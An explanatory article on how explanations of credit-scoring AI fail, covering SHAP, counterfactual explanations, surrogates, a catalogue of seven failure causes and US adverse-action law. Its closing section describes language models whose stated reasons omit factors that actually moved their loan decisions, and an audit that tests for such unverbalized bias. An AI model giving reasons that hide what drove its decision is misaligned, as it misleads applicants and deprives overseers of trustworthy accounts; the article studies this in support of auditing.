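# How explanations of AI decisions fail: unfaithful, unstable, incoherent, revealing and cherry-picked explanations

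## Explanations of credit decisions and the list of ways they fail

An explanation of an AI decision states why or how an AI system produced a given output from a given input. Banks, hospitals and courts use statistical models to make or support decisions about people, and many of these models are too complicated for anyone to trace by hand. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for explaining what such systems do. The need for explanations predates the term XAI. MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026).

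Credit scoring is a good example of how explanations of AI decisions fail, because lenders refuse people every day and often have to tell them why. An explanation may cite a factor that the model never used, or change when the software runs again. It may also confuse the person who receives it, reveal a trade secret or private data, or leave out evidence that would have embarrassed the lender.

### From an application to a decision

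A credit score condenses what a lender knows about an applicant into one number. Scoring once used a few variables, such as income, employment history and repayment record. According to *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025), lenders can now add transaction data and data from people's online activity, which can make credit available to young adults or recent migrants whose files contain too little information for the older method.

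A credit model turns its inputs, called features, into a score, and the lender's system then makes a separate decision by comparing the score with a threshold. A bank may, for example, combine the estimated probability of default with the interest rate to get an expected profit, and then lend to a fairly risky applicant because the rate is high. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) uses this case to show that a refusal does not amount to a prediction that the applicant will default.

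Take a toy model with three features:

| Feature | Favourable value | Points if favourable | Points otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | at least $3,000 | 30 | 10 |
| Payment record | no late payments | 30 | 10 |
| Loan size | at most $10,000 | 20 | 0 |

Approval takes 50 points. Ana earns $2,800 a month, has no late payments and asks for $12,000. She gets 10 + 30 + 0 = 40 points, and the bank refuses her. With an income of $3,000 she would have had 60 points, and with a loan of $10,000 she would also have had 60. (Each favourable value is worth 20 points more than its alternative, so the only possible totals are 20, 40, 60 and 80. The pass mark of 50 therefore comes down to a rule that at least two of the three features must be favourable.)

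This model needs no special explanation method, since Ana could read the table. Linear regression is similarly easy to interpret. If the coefficient for age is 2, the score rises by 2 for each year of age, other things being equal. But models this simple tend to give the same score to borrowers with quite different risks. Random forests (large collections of decision trees) and neural networks can pick up interactions among hundreds of variables, and they often predict default better. A plain logistic regression could still do better on new applicants where creditworthiness depends on income and education in some simple way, but Bauer and colleagues think that real credit markets are seldom so simple.

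Nobody can read a neural network the way Ana reads her table, so once the model has made its decision, the lender runs a second procedure to produce a post-hoc explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs a simpler approximation to explain it. Martens and colleagues find it ironic that the remedy for one opaque system is another layer of technical complexity. The scoring model and the explanation procedure can fail separately, so a sound model may come with a false account of how it works.

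European law gives lenders another reason to explain their decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian consumer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of a negative credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she had a right to the relevant information about the procedure and principles behind the score, in a concise and intelligible form. Bauer and colleagues read the judgment as favouring explanations that tell a person why they received their score and what they could change to get a different one. Only one of the two main types of post-hoc method is designed to produce such explanations.

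### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. Bauer and colleagues describe an applicant with a credit score of 720, where the average is 650. The attribution divides the 70-point difference among the applicant's features. A high income adds 30 points, having no late payments adds 25, a low debt-to-income ratio adds 20 and a long credit history adds 10, while a recently opened account subtracts 10 and heavy use of existing credit subtracts 5.

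The best-known family of such methods is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP estimates Shapley values, a device from game theory for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the prize. The value for feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

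where *F* is the set of all features and *S* is any subset that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* keep the applicant's own values and SHAP fills in the rest from a set of comparison cases, the background data. In words: line up the features in some order, add them one at a time, and note how far the output moves when feature *i* joins. Do this for every possible order and take the average. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

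Suppose that half of the bank's comparison applicants earn at least $3,000, four in five have no late payments, and half ask for $10,000 or less. These applicants then average 20 points for income, 26 for payment record and 10 for loan size, a total of 56. Compared with these averages, Ana's income counts −10, her payment record +4 and her loan size −10, so her score is 56 − 16 = 40. The order in which the features join makes no difference in her case because the points add up.

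When features interact, the number of points each one adds depends heavily on the order in which they are added, and the feature with the largest average share can be irrelevant to the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an example with three yes/no features, all of them present, and the score *A*₁ + *A*₂ + 10*A*₁*A*₃ + 10*A*₂*A*₃, which comes to 22. The system decides positively at any score of 1 or more. Feature *A*₃ adds 20 points if it joins last, 10 if it joins second, and nothing if it joins first. Its average is 10, while *A*₁ and *A*₂ get 6 each. Yet without *A*₃ the score would still be 2, and the decision would be the same.

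Computing the attribution for the decision itself does not solve the problem. Fernández-Loría and colleagues compare two systems. In one, the decision changes only if two features both change; in the other, changing either is enough. Yet in both systems, each feature has a Shapley value of one half for the decision. Ana's attribution gives income and loan size −10 each, so she likewise cannot tell whether she has to change one or both. If the bank raised its pass mark from 50 to 70, she would have to change both, but the attribution of her score would stay the same. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not fault SHAP for this, since its purpose was to explain predictions. The problem arises when a lender gives the numbers to someone who wants an explanation of a decision.

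SHAP still has a strong mathematical basis. Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that split an output into a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions. The effects must add up to the model's actual output. An absent feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes more, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not go down. This uniqueness holds only once someone has decided how to fill in the absent features, and the theorem doesn't determine that choice. Exact calculation also becomes impractical as the number of features grows, so software usually samples, and repeated runs can then disagree, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) find in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*.

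### Counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a lender tells an applicant that her income was £30,000 and that she would have got the loan with £45,000. The lender can find this out by trying altered inputs and observing the output, without having to describe the inside of the model.

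Ana's refusal has two such explanations, one about her income and one about the size of the loan. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a definition that picks out exactly these. Let *C* be the decision system, *c* the decision it gave for applicant *I*, and *I′*(*E*) the same applicant after the features in a set *E* have moved to some reference value. Then *E* explains the decision if and only if

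$$C(I'(E)) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad C(I'(E')) = c \;\text{ for every proper subset } E' \text{ of } E$$

A counterfactual explanation is a set of changes that would flip the decision, with no smaller part of the set being enough to flip it. Changing Ana's income to the reference value of $3,000 qualifies, and so does changing her loan size to $10,000. Making both changes would take her to 80 points, but the pair doesn't qualify because either change alone would be enough. Her payment record appears in no explanation because changing it could only lower her score, so a counterfactual explanation of her refusal will never show that it helped her.

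The choice of reference value depends on who is asking. A manager who wants to know why the bank turned down an application may be satisfied to learn that the income was below average. For the applicant, Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest values taken from similar people whom the bank approved. Wachter and colleagues start from the smallest change that would reverse the decision, what philosophers call the "closest possible world", but they leave open how to measure closeness. This is hard in Ana's case because there is no neutral way to say whether an extra $200 a month of income is a smaller change than $2,000 off a loan.

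Not every counterfactual explanation gives the applicant recourse, meaning a change she can make that would turn the refusal into an approval. Ana can ask for a smaller loan, but her employer decides whether she gets a raise. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a starker example, in which a doctor's software warns a man of a heart attack and would not have done so if he were a woman. That explains the warning but gives him nothing he can act on. Their search procedure therefore lets the user assign a penalty to each feature, so that it ranks explanations with features nobody can change last or leaves them out.

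Both explanations of Ana's refusal are correct, and the bank may well send her only one. Hwang and colleagues use the term "explanation multiplicity" when one case has several valid but different explanations. They apply it to repeated runs of SHAP, but it also fits Ana's situation.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Suppose the bank tells Ana that she would have got the loan with an income of $3,000. This explanation describes how the bank's table of points works. The table would give the same answer even if income had nothing to do with repayment, so Ana can't conclude that people who earn $3,000 repay their loans and people who earn $2,800 don't.

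Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from the question "why am I not credit-worthy". We can answer the first by changing the system's inputs and observing its outputs. This makes causes inside a computer system easier to establish than causes in nature, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe. Whether Ana is creditworthy depends on what leads people to default, which probing the model can't establish. Models often predict well from proxies, features that correlate with the outcome without causing it.

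Wachter and colleagues give the example of trusting someone because they are a Capricorn. If a lender's model gave extra points to Capricorns, "with a birthday in early January you would have got the loan" would accurately explain a refusal but make no sense as an account of credit risk. The confusion arises partly because causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of real interventions, also uses the term "counterfactual". Shmueli and Martens (2025) compare the two usages and find that they differ in both concept and practice.

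This distinction affects how SHAP calculates its values. When SHAP treats Ana's loan size as absent, it can draw replacement loan sizes from all comparison applicants, regardless of income, or only from those with incomes like hers. The unrestricted draw, called interventional, breaks the link between income and loan size and may produce combinations that never occur. The restricted draw, called observational, keeps the link but can assign importance to a feature the model does not use, just because it is correlated with one the model does use. Some researchers saw this dilemma as a reason to stop using Shapley values for explanation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each version has its proper use.

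Chen and colleagues tested this on two problems. For lending, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another, while tracking the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster under the interventional ranking than under the observational one. This is to be expected, as they explain, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is precisely the effect of setting that feature to its average. For theLendingClub test's biological counterpart, they took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and checked which ranking recovered more of the 40. The observational ranking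 did, because it spreads credit over correlated genes and the model had kept only some of them. A refused applicant needs an explanation of the particular model that stands between her and the loan, whereas a biologist looking for genes to study cares little about any one fitted model.

Professionals still treat the two questions as one. In *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), Cickovic and Serafino, who review models at the Bank of England, generated artificial data sets of 50,000 rows and 50 features from a known linear formula. They fitted four kinds of model and applied four popular explanation methods, including SHAP. They then compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking in the formula. They did this 500 times. With independent features, the rankings agreed almost perfectly. With mildly correlated features (a median correlation of about 0.20), the typical agreement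 fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that such methods can obscure the real drivers of a model's behaviour. But they judge explanations against the process that generated the data. A model trained on correlated features may use one in place of another, and an entirely faithful explanation of that model would then do badly on their test. The experiment gives good reason not to read SHAP values as facts about borrowers, but it is weaker evidence about whether applicants like Ana get a true account of what the model did.

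### The catalogue of seven causes

In August 2024, management and computer science researchers met practitioners at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss the use of AI in business decisions. Feuerriegel, Provost and Shmueli report in *Leveraging AI for Management Decision-Making* that the participants disagreed sharply over whether explainable AI works as promised in practice. The participants found little consensus on what a good explanation is, worried that explanations designed for compliance create a false sense of accountability, and decided to write a commentary.

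The preprint *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* by Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) followed in April 2025, and the journal *Business & Information Systems Engineering* accepted a revised version in June 2026. The paper has 17 authors, including David Martens of the University of Antwerp, Galit Shmueli of National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan and Foster Provost of New York University. TU Dortmund's *New Research Note in Business & Information Systems Engineering* calls the article a community project.

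The catalogue starts from the lack of consensus at the seminar. Following work in cognitive psychology, Martens and colleagues call an explanation good when it fits the recipient's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the thing being explained behaves. The fit depends on the explanation's purpose, which may be to win acceptance for a system, justify a single decision, expose faulty reasoning, improve the model, or help people learn over the longer term. It also depends on the reader. A developer hunting for errors wants detail that would overwhelm Ana, while a regulator wants formal documentation. Context matters too, since a credit refusal calls for more explanation than an online advertisement does. Martens and colleagues infer that producing a good explanation is an ill-defined problem that no single standard or algorithm will solve.

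However, an explanation may match what a reader already believes precisely because it is wrong about the model. In one case from the catalogue, a doctor follows flawed advice because the explanation does not contradict the doctor's own view. Matching the reader's beliefs therefore cannot be the only test, and the list of what makes explanations bad begins with a property that doesn't depend on them.

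| Root cause | Definition | Example from credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The explanation is at odds with the model and data, or inconsistent in some more general way | It cites "employment stability", which the model does not use |
| Irrelevant | It does not suit the context or the reader's needs, or has too much or too little detail | It lists every available feature, although most had no effect on this applicant's decision or even on the score |
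| Unstable | It may differ between runs on the same data and model | Two SHAP runs with different random seeds (starting points for the software's random draws) give different "important" features |
| Incoherent | It is too complex or unclear for the reader, contradicts itself, or clashes with the reader's beliefs without showing why | A lay applicant receives a SHAP explanation as the reason for a refusal |
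| Revealing | It exposes personal, sensitive or proprietary information | "If your income were higher than $3,000" gives away a cut-off in the bank's model |
| Unnecessary | The reader does not need it, or it is redundant | An applicant gets a list of the top 100 features when $200 more income would have secured the loan |
| Cherry-picked | It highlights some evidence and ignores evidence that contradicts it or that the lender wants to keep from the public | The bank tells a woman that she needed more income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan, and withholds that the model would have approved her as a man |

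Martens and colleagues made up the examples as illustrations, and their catalogue has no figures on how often any of these failures occurs. They call for studies of how common and how severe each cause is, and of how the causes lead to the seven harms they also list, from wrong decisions to breaches of privacy. The preprint called the $3,000 in the revealing example a "decision threshold", which the journal version corrects to "binning threshold". The correction makes sense because in Ana's model $3,000 is the edge of an income band, while the decision threshold is the pass mark of 50 points. Ana could learn where the income band ends without learning the pass mark.

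The sections below cover unfaithful, unstable, incoherent, revealing and cherry-picked explanations in full. They discuss irrelevant and unnecessary explanations alongside incoherent ones, because all three involve a mismatch between the explanation and its reader, and the catalogue does not clearly separate them. For example, a list of 100 features given to an applicant who, like Ana, is $200 short could equally illustrate excessive detail, which the catalogue classes as irrelevance.

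The definition of "unfaithful" needs to be narrower before anyone can test for it. It treats an explanation as faithful only if it is consistent with both the model and the data, but the experiments of Chen and colleagues show that these requirements can conflict. An attribution that respects the correlations in the data may credit a feature that the model ignores. For a refused applicant, consistency with the model has to come first, so an explanation is unfaithful here if it cites factors that the model did not use or omits factors that it did.

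## Explanations that cite factors the model did not use

Suppose the bank tells Ana that it refused her because of "employment stability", the reason Martens and colleagues use as their example of an unfaithful explanation. In Ana's case anyone can see the fault, because the table of points has rows for income, payment record and loan size but none for employment.

An explanation can be unfaithful in two ways, which the catalogue doesn't separate. It is unsound if it cites a factor that had no influence on the output, and incomplete if it omits one that did. The letter about employment stability is both, since it also leaves out Ana's income and the size of her loan. A letter that cited only the loan size would be sound but incomplete.

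Almost every explanation is incomplete to some degree. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) objects that an explanation fully capturing how a black box decides would make the same predictions, so nobody would need the black box. This objection works against explanations that imitate the model, but has less force against a counterfactual explanation, which reports an output of the model itself. "With a loan of $10,000 you would have been approved" is exactly true of Ana's model, although it covers only one of the two changes that would have helped her. However many reasons the lender owes her, each should be a factor the model used.

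"Influence" can also mean more than one thing. Job tenure has no effect on anyone's score under Ana's model. Her payment record does affect her score, but no change to it would have got her the loan. So the model did not use job tenure in any sense. The same is true of her payment record only if "using" a factor means that changing it could have reversed this refusal. Much of the argument about SHAP depends on which of these meanings people have in mind.

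### Testing a reason by changing the input

The obvious test of soundness is to change only the cited factor and run the model again. Changing Ana's job tenure from eight months to ten years leaves her score at 10 + 30 + 0 = 40, while changing only her loan size to $10,000 raises it to 60. With three features, a tester can repeat the tenure change for all eight combinations of favourable and unfavourable values and so prove that tenure never matters. This is impossible when a model has hundreds of features, and a result of "no change" then holds only for the applicants and values tested.

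The test can easily miss a factor that the model used. If the tester raises Ana's income by only $100, her score stays at 40 because the band starts at $3,000, and income looks as irrelevant as job tenure. Carl earns $2,500, has late payments, wants $15,000 and has 20 points. Any single improvement takes him to 40, which is still a refusal, so a tester who looks only at the decision would conclude that none of his three features mattered. The tester has to look at the score as well, or change features in pairs.

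The tester also has to check whether each cited factor raised or lowered the score. A late payment would lower Ana's score to 20, so if the bank blamed her payment record, the explanation would pass a test of whether the record affects her score, even though the record helped her. Even a careful test of the cited factors can't reveal omissions. To find those, the tester has to vary the factors that the letter left out.

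The test must also cover the whole system. Martens and colleagues point out that an AI system may combine several models with decision logic, business rules and blacklists. If the bank had a rule that, before any scoring, turned away anyone with less than a year in their job, "employment stability" would be the true reason for Ana's refusal, but a test of the scoring model alone would wrongly reject that explanation.

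### How the wrong factor gets into the explanation

A bank can give a false reason without anyone there inventing it. One common cause is a surrogate, a simple model that an analyst fits to the outputs of a complicated one and then reads the reasons from. LIME, another popular explanation method, fits such a surrogate to the model's behaviour around a single applicant. Martens and colleagues warn that a surrogate can attribute a refusal to insufficient income when income has no effect on the system's output.

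For example, half of the bank's comparison applicants earn at least $3,000, four in five have no late payments, and half ask for $10,000 or less. If these three facts are independent of one another, Ana's model approves 90% of the higher earners and 40% of the lower earners. A crude surrogate that approves everyone with an income of at least $3,000 and rejects everyone else would agree with the model in 75% of cases.

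Now suppose that half of the applicants have spent two years or more in their job, and that nine in ten of them earn at least $3,000, compared with one in ten of the others. A surrogate that approves everyone with two years in their job agrees with the model in 70% of cases. Job tenure isn't an input to the model, yet the tenure rule matches its decisions nearly as often as the income rule does. An analyst whose data lacked incomes might well choose the tenure rule, which would lead to the letter about employment stability. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't prove that a surrogate relies on the same factors as the model.

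Correlation can mislead SHAP in a similar way, depending on how it fills in the absent features. Add job tenure to Ana's attribution as a fourth feature, and count her eight months as short. The average applicant gets 20 points for income, but the average applicant with short tenure gets only 12, because few of them earn $3,000. Under the observational version, which respects such correlations, there are two orders to consider:

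- If income joins first, it takes her from 20 to 10, and tenure then adds nothing.
- If tenure joins first, it takes her from 20 to 12, and income then takes her from 12 to 10.

The averages are −6 for income and −4 for job tenure. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the interventional version always gives 0 to a feature the model does not use. Tenure therefore gets 0 and income gets the full −10. A bank that took its reasons from the observational version could in good faith give Ana her job tenure as a reason, even though the model did not use it.

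The interventional version has its own weakness, because it creates applicants who could not exist. Cickovic and Serafino give loan amount and monthly repayment as features that naturally go together. If they are filled in independently, some imaginary applicants will borrow $50,000 and repay $20 a month. The lender never trained the model on such people, so the model's scores for them may be arbitrary, but those scores go into the average like any others. A feature that the model ignores still gets zero, but the sizes of the other attributions may depend on how the model scores these impossible applicants. This doesn't affect Ana's table, because its points simply add up, but it can affect a neural network. The observational version avoids the impossible applicants, but it requires estimating how all the features vary together, which Cickovic and Serafino consider demanding and fragile when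 there are many features.

All of this can happen by accident, but Martens and colleagues warn that lenders can also mislead deliberately, so that explanations make an unfair model look fair.

### What the Bank of England staff simulation tested

In a simulation published in June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino tried to measure how much damage correlation does. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model (a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) and a neural network. Besides SHAP and LIME, they applied partial dependence plots, which trace the average prediction as one feature varies, and permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values reduces a model's accuracy.

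When features were correlated, agreement between the explanations' feature rankings and the ranking in the formula that generated the data typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. In many runs, one of the formula's three most heavily weighted features fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight rose towards the top.

An explanation that is faithful to the model can still score badly here if the model relies on one correlated feature in place of another. The linear regression could help separate such cases from real errors of explanation. With 50,000 rows and only mild correlation, its fitted coefficients should be close to the true ones unless the noise is very large, so the model should nearly match the formula. Poor agreement between its explanations and the formula would then suggest a fault in the explanation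 method. But the range of 0.3 to 0.8 covers all four models, so it can't show on its own how much of the fall is due to unfaithful explanations. A more direct test would change the inputs of each fitted model and compare the effects with the explanation, as Chen and colleagues did for their loan model.

Cickovic and Serafino suggest testing how a model's outputs respond to structured "what if" changes in the inputs, which is close to the test described above. They also suggest grouping correlated features under headings such as credit behaviour or stability, and reporting one figure per group. Grouping is sensible for an analyst who wants to know what causes default, but it could bring back the original problem for Ana. If the bank put income and job tenure in a "stability" group, her 10 lost points would appear under that heading, and the letter might again cite employment stability.

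### Exact Shapley values and irrelevant features

The failures so far came from poor imitation, correlated data or impossible applicants. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, removed all three. They used small functions of yes/no features, treated every combination of inputs as equally likely, and calculated the Shapley values exactly. Because the features were independent, the observational and interventional versions were identical, so the results don't depend on which is used. They set out to check the SHAP software against the exact values, and found that the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. The exact values also gave importance to features that had none by the paper's definition.

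Their definition of relevance comes from logic. Let *κ* be the classifier, *v* the applicant's inputs and *x* any other possible inputs. A set of features *X* is sufficient for the output if

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \bigl(x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in X\bigr) \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

In words, if the features in *X* keep the applicant's values, the output stays the same whatever values the other features take. If no smaller part of *X* is enough to guarantee this, *X* is an abductive explanation. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. The only abductive explanation for Ana's refusal is income together with loan size. Because both are unfavourable, she is refused whatever her payment record, so the record is irrelevant.

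*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a two-feature example that can be applied to credit scoring by rescaling the numbers. A lender gives 40 points to every applicant with a short credit history, because it has too little data to judge them. Applicants with a long history get points according to their payment record. An applicant needs 50 points to be approved.

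| | No late payments | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 40 | 40 |
| Long credit history | 50 | 10 |

Dana has a short credit history and no late payments. She gets 40 points, and the lender refuses her. The length of her history is relevant because she would have had 50 points with a long one, but her payment record is irrelevant because it can't make any difference while her history is short.

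If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 35. Adding Dana's history first raises the score from 35 to 40, and adding her record then changes nothing. Adding her record first raises the score by 10, because the average among people without late payments is 45, and adding her history then lowers it by 5. The Shapley values average these two orders. SHAP therefore assigns (5 − 5)/2 = 0 to her history, which alone settled her score, and (0 + 10)/2 = 5 to her record, which made no difference. Neither value is negative, so a lender looking for a reason to refuse her would not find one.

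The history's effects had opposite signs and cancelled out. *Regional Explanations* (2026) calls this a general weakness of Shapley values for individual predictions, because the contributions to different subsets can be positive or negative.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, show how much Shapley values can depend on cases unlike the one being explained. They imagine a college model that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. It always predicts one for honours students. In one version of the model, the exact values for an honours student from the city who studies science are 0 for honours status, 0.08 for the urban home and −0.5 for the field of study. They then change only the predictions for arts students without honours, from 4 and 7 activities to 2 and 3. Honours status now has the largest value, about 0.28, although the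 predictions for honours students are the same as before.

They also checked every yes/no function of four yes/no variables, except the two that always give the same answer, for several possible disagreements between Shapley values and relevance. The most common disagreement occurred in more than 99% of the functions, and another in only 1.9%. None showed a complete reversal like Dana's, with zero for every relevant feature and a nonzero value for every irrelevant one. Dana's score has three possible values, whereas these functions have only two. Létoffé and colleagues have since constructed a continuous model with the same fault, so the fault doesn't require a score that jumps between values.

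### Is the fault in SHAP or in the definition?

Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but whether it makes SHAP misleading depends on what one wants to know. The logical definition identifies which facts guaranteed a decision, while a Shapley value measures how each fact moved the output away from an average. Ana's refusal shows the difference. With an approval counted as 1, a refusal as 0, and the same comparison applicants as before, SHAP gives her income and loan size about −0.36 each and her payment record +0.07. Under the logical definition, the +0.07 is an error because her record is irrelevant to the refusal. But it seems fair to tell Ana that her clean record counted in her favour and was not enough.

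Relevance also depends on which outputs count as the same. For numerical scores, Létoffé and colleagues let the user choose a tolerance. Suppose Dana's lender treats scores within 10 points of each other as the same. Then 40 and 50 are the same result, and having no late payments is enough to guarantee it. Her payment record is now relevant, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

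The other choice is the value function, the rule that gives each subset of features its value before SHAP does any averaging. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) sets out several versions, including a baseline version that takes the missing features from one reference case instead of a whole population. Dana's attribution changes completely with these choices:

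| Output explained and comparison used | Short history | No late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Score, average of all four kinds of applicant | 0 | +5 |
| Decision (approval = 1), same average | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| Score, one approved applicant with a long history and no late payments | −10 | 0 |
| Score, one refused applicant with a long history and late payments | +10 | +20 |

If the lender explains the decision, or compares Dana with somebody it approved, her short history comes out as the main reason. This is the best defence of SHAP, and an approved applicant is a natural comparison for someone who wants to know why she failed. However, the last row shows that using a single reference case does not by itself solve the problem. *The Explanation Game* (2025), by the same group of critics, also rejects baselines as inadequate, but agrees that the limitations come from the value function and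 not from Shapley values themselves.

The critics therefore propose a different value function, which gives a subset of features 1 if it is sufficient for the output and 0 if it isn't. Dana's short history then scores 1 and her record 0. Their method guarantees that a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In experiments on 11 data sets, Létoffé and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's, using an overlap measure where 1 is a perfect match. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies iris flowers, 0.37 for a logistic regression on census data and zero for a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which fits the lowest of these results better than the highest. The comparison also uses their own definition of importance as the standard.

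The new scores would give Ana, a refused applicant, ½ for income, ½ for loan size and 0 for her payment record, which the model did not use. But like SHAP scores, they would stay the same if the bank raised its pass mark to 70, so she can't use them to work out whether one change would be enough to get the loan.

Researchers outside the group have taken the criticism seriously but have not simply adopted the remedy. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) considers it natural to require that irrelevant features get a score of zero. But deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in every case, and any measure that meets the requirement is hard to compute for the same reason. Huang and Marques-Silva had expected this difficulty in 2023. The critics' software therefore estimates its scores by sampling, and for complex models it checks sufficiency only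 against a sample of cases.

According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), SHAP values give no definite information about a model without further assumptions about what kind of model it is. They become informative if they are locally stable, meaning that each feature's SHAP value stays within a set tolerance for all similar cases. In one medical example, the SHAP value for age was positive for some patients and negative for others of nearly the same age.

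Dana's attribution fails such a check. If she had a late payment, her score would still be 40, but the value for her record would go from +5 to −5 and the value for her history from 0 to +10. A lender who compared her with that one neighbour would have noticed that something was wrong. This comparison takes much less computation than deciding relevance, but it can only show that there is a problem, not supply the correct reason.

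The counterexamples refute a common reading of SHAP, that a value of zero means a feature had no importance. They don't show that SHAP cites features the model never uses. In interventional SHAP, an unused feature always gets zero. But a feature the model does use can also get zero, as Dana's short history shows, so SHAP values alone can't establish which factors a lender should put in its letter.

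### The US duty to give accurate reasons

In the United States, an unfaithful explanation of a credit refusal can be illegal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons, and Regulation B sets out what the adverse action notice must contain. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors the system scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. These requirements therefore prohibit unsound explanations and the more serious kind of incomplete ones.

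The commentary also requires lenders to explain the model rather than the world. A lender has to give the actual reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, as in the commentary's example of the age of a car. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. Dana's lender could just write "length of credit history".

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In May 2022 it stated that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. It added that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. In September 2023 it addressed Regulation B's sample form, which lists common reasons such as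 length of employment. A lender may not tick the nearest reason if the real one is different. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason.

In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. The Act, Regulation B and the commentary with its accuracy requirement remain in force. Lenders no longer have the bureau's explicit statements about complex models and post-hoc methods, but their duty never depended on those statements, and applicants can sue under the Act themselves. If a bank cited Ana's job tenure because observational SHAP gave it −4 points, it would still be citing a factor that its model had not scored. Dana's lender would still have to name her short credit history, even though SHAP gave it zero.

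## Explanations by language models that omit what moved the decision

A scoring model like Ana's produces only a number, which someone then has to explain. A language model can read a whole application, decide on it and write out its reasons. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. If it writes the decision first, it then generates reasons that suit that decision. A lender can also ask for the reasons first, as a chain of thought, so that the decision can draw on them. But the model still computes the decision from the application as well as the reasons, so a detail in the application can affect the decision without appearing in the reasons.

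Nothing in this process checks whether the stated reasons caused the decision. SHAP values have to add up to the model's output, whereas a language model's paragraph about debt and income only has to be a likely continuation of the text before it. An omitted detail can also affect the decision by changing how the model judges the stated reasons, for example if it describes the same debt as alarming in one version of an application and manageable in another where only that detail differs. The explanation is then incomplete and may also be unsound.

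Language models also have a more modest use in lending, putting SHAP values into words. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, give an example from a German data set in which a letter tells a refused applicant that the 48 months they wanted for repayment is far longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. Here a separate scoring model has made the decision, and anyone with the SHAP values can check the letter against them. When the language model itself decides, there are no such values, so an auditor has to change the application and see whether the decision changes.

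### A test for unmentioned factors

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of audit. They call a factor an "unverbalized bias" if it systematically shifts a model's decisions but the model rarely cites it as a reason. To test a factor, they make two copies of each application that differ only in that factor and have the model decide on both. For example, Ana could mention belonging to a Hindu temple in one copy of her application and to a church in the other.

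Let *M*(*x*) be 1 if the model approves application *x* and 0 if it refuses. For a factor *c*, let *x*⁺ be the copy that has the factor and *x*⁻ the copy that lacks it or has its opposite. The pairs whose decisions differ fall into two groups:

$$D^+ = \{x : M(x^+)=1,\ M(x^-)=0\}, \qquad D^- = \{x : M(x^+)=0,\ M(x^-)=1\}$$

The factor is an unverbalized bias if *D*⁺ and *D*⁻ differ in size by more than chance would explain, and if

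$$\frac{1}{|D^+ \cup D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^+ \cup D^-} V(x) \le 0.3$$

where *V*(*x*) is 1 if the reasons for either copy cite the factor and 0 otherwise. In words, the factor moves decisions in one direction more than the other, and the model cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

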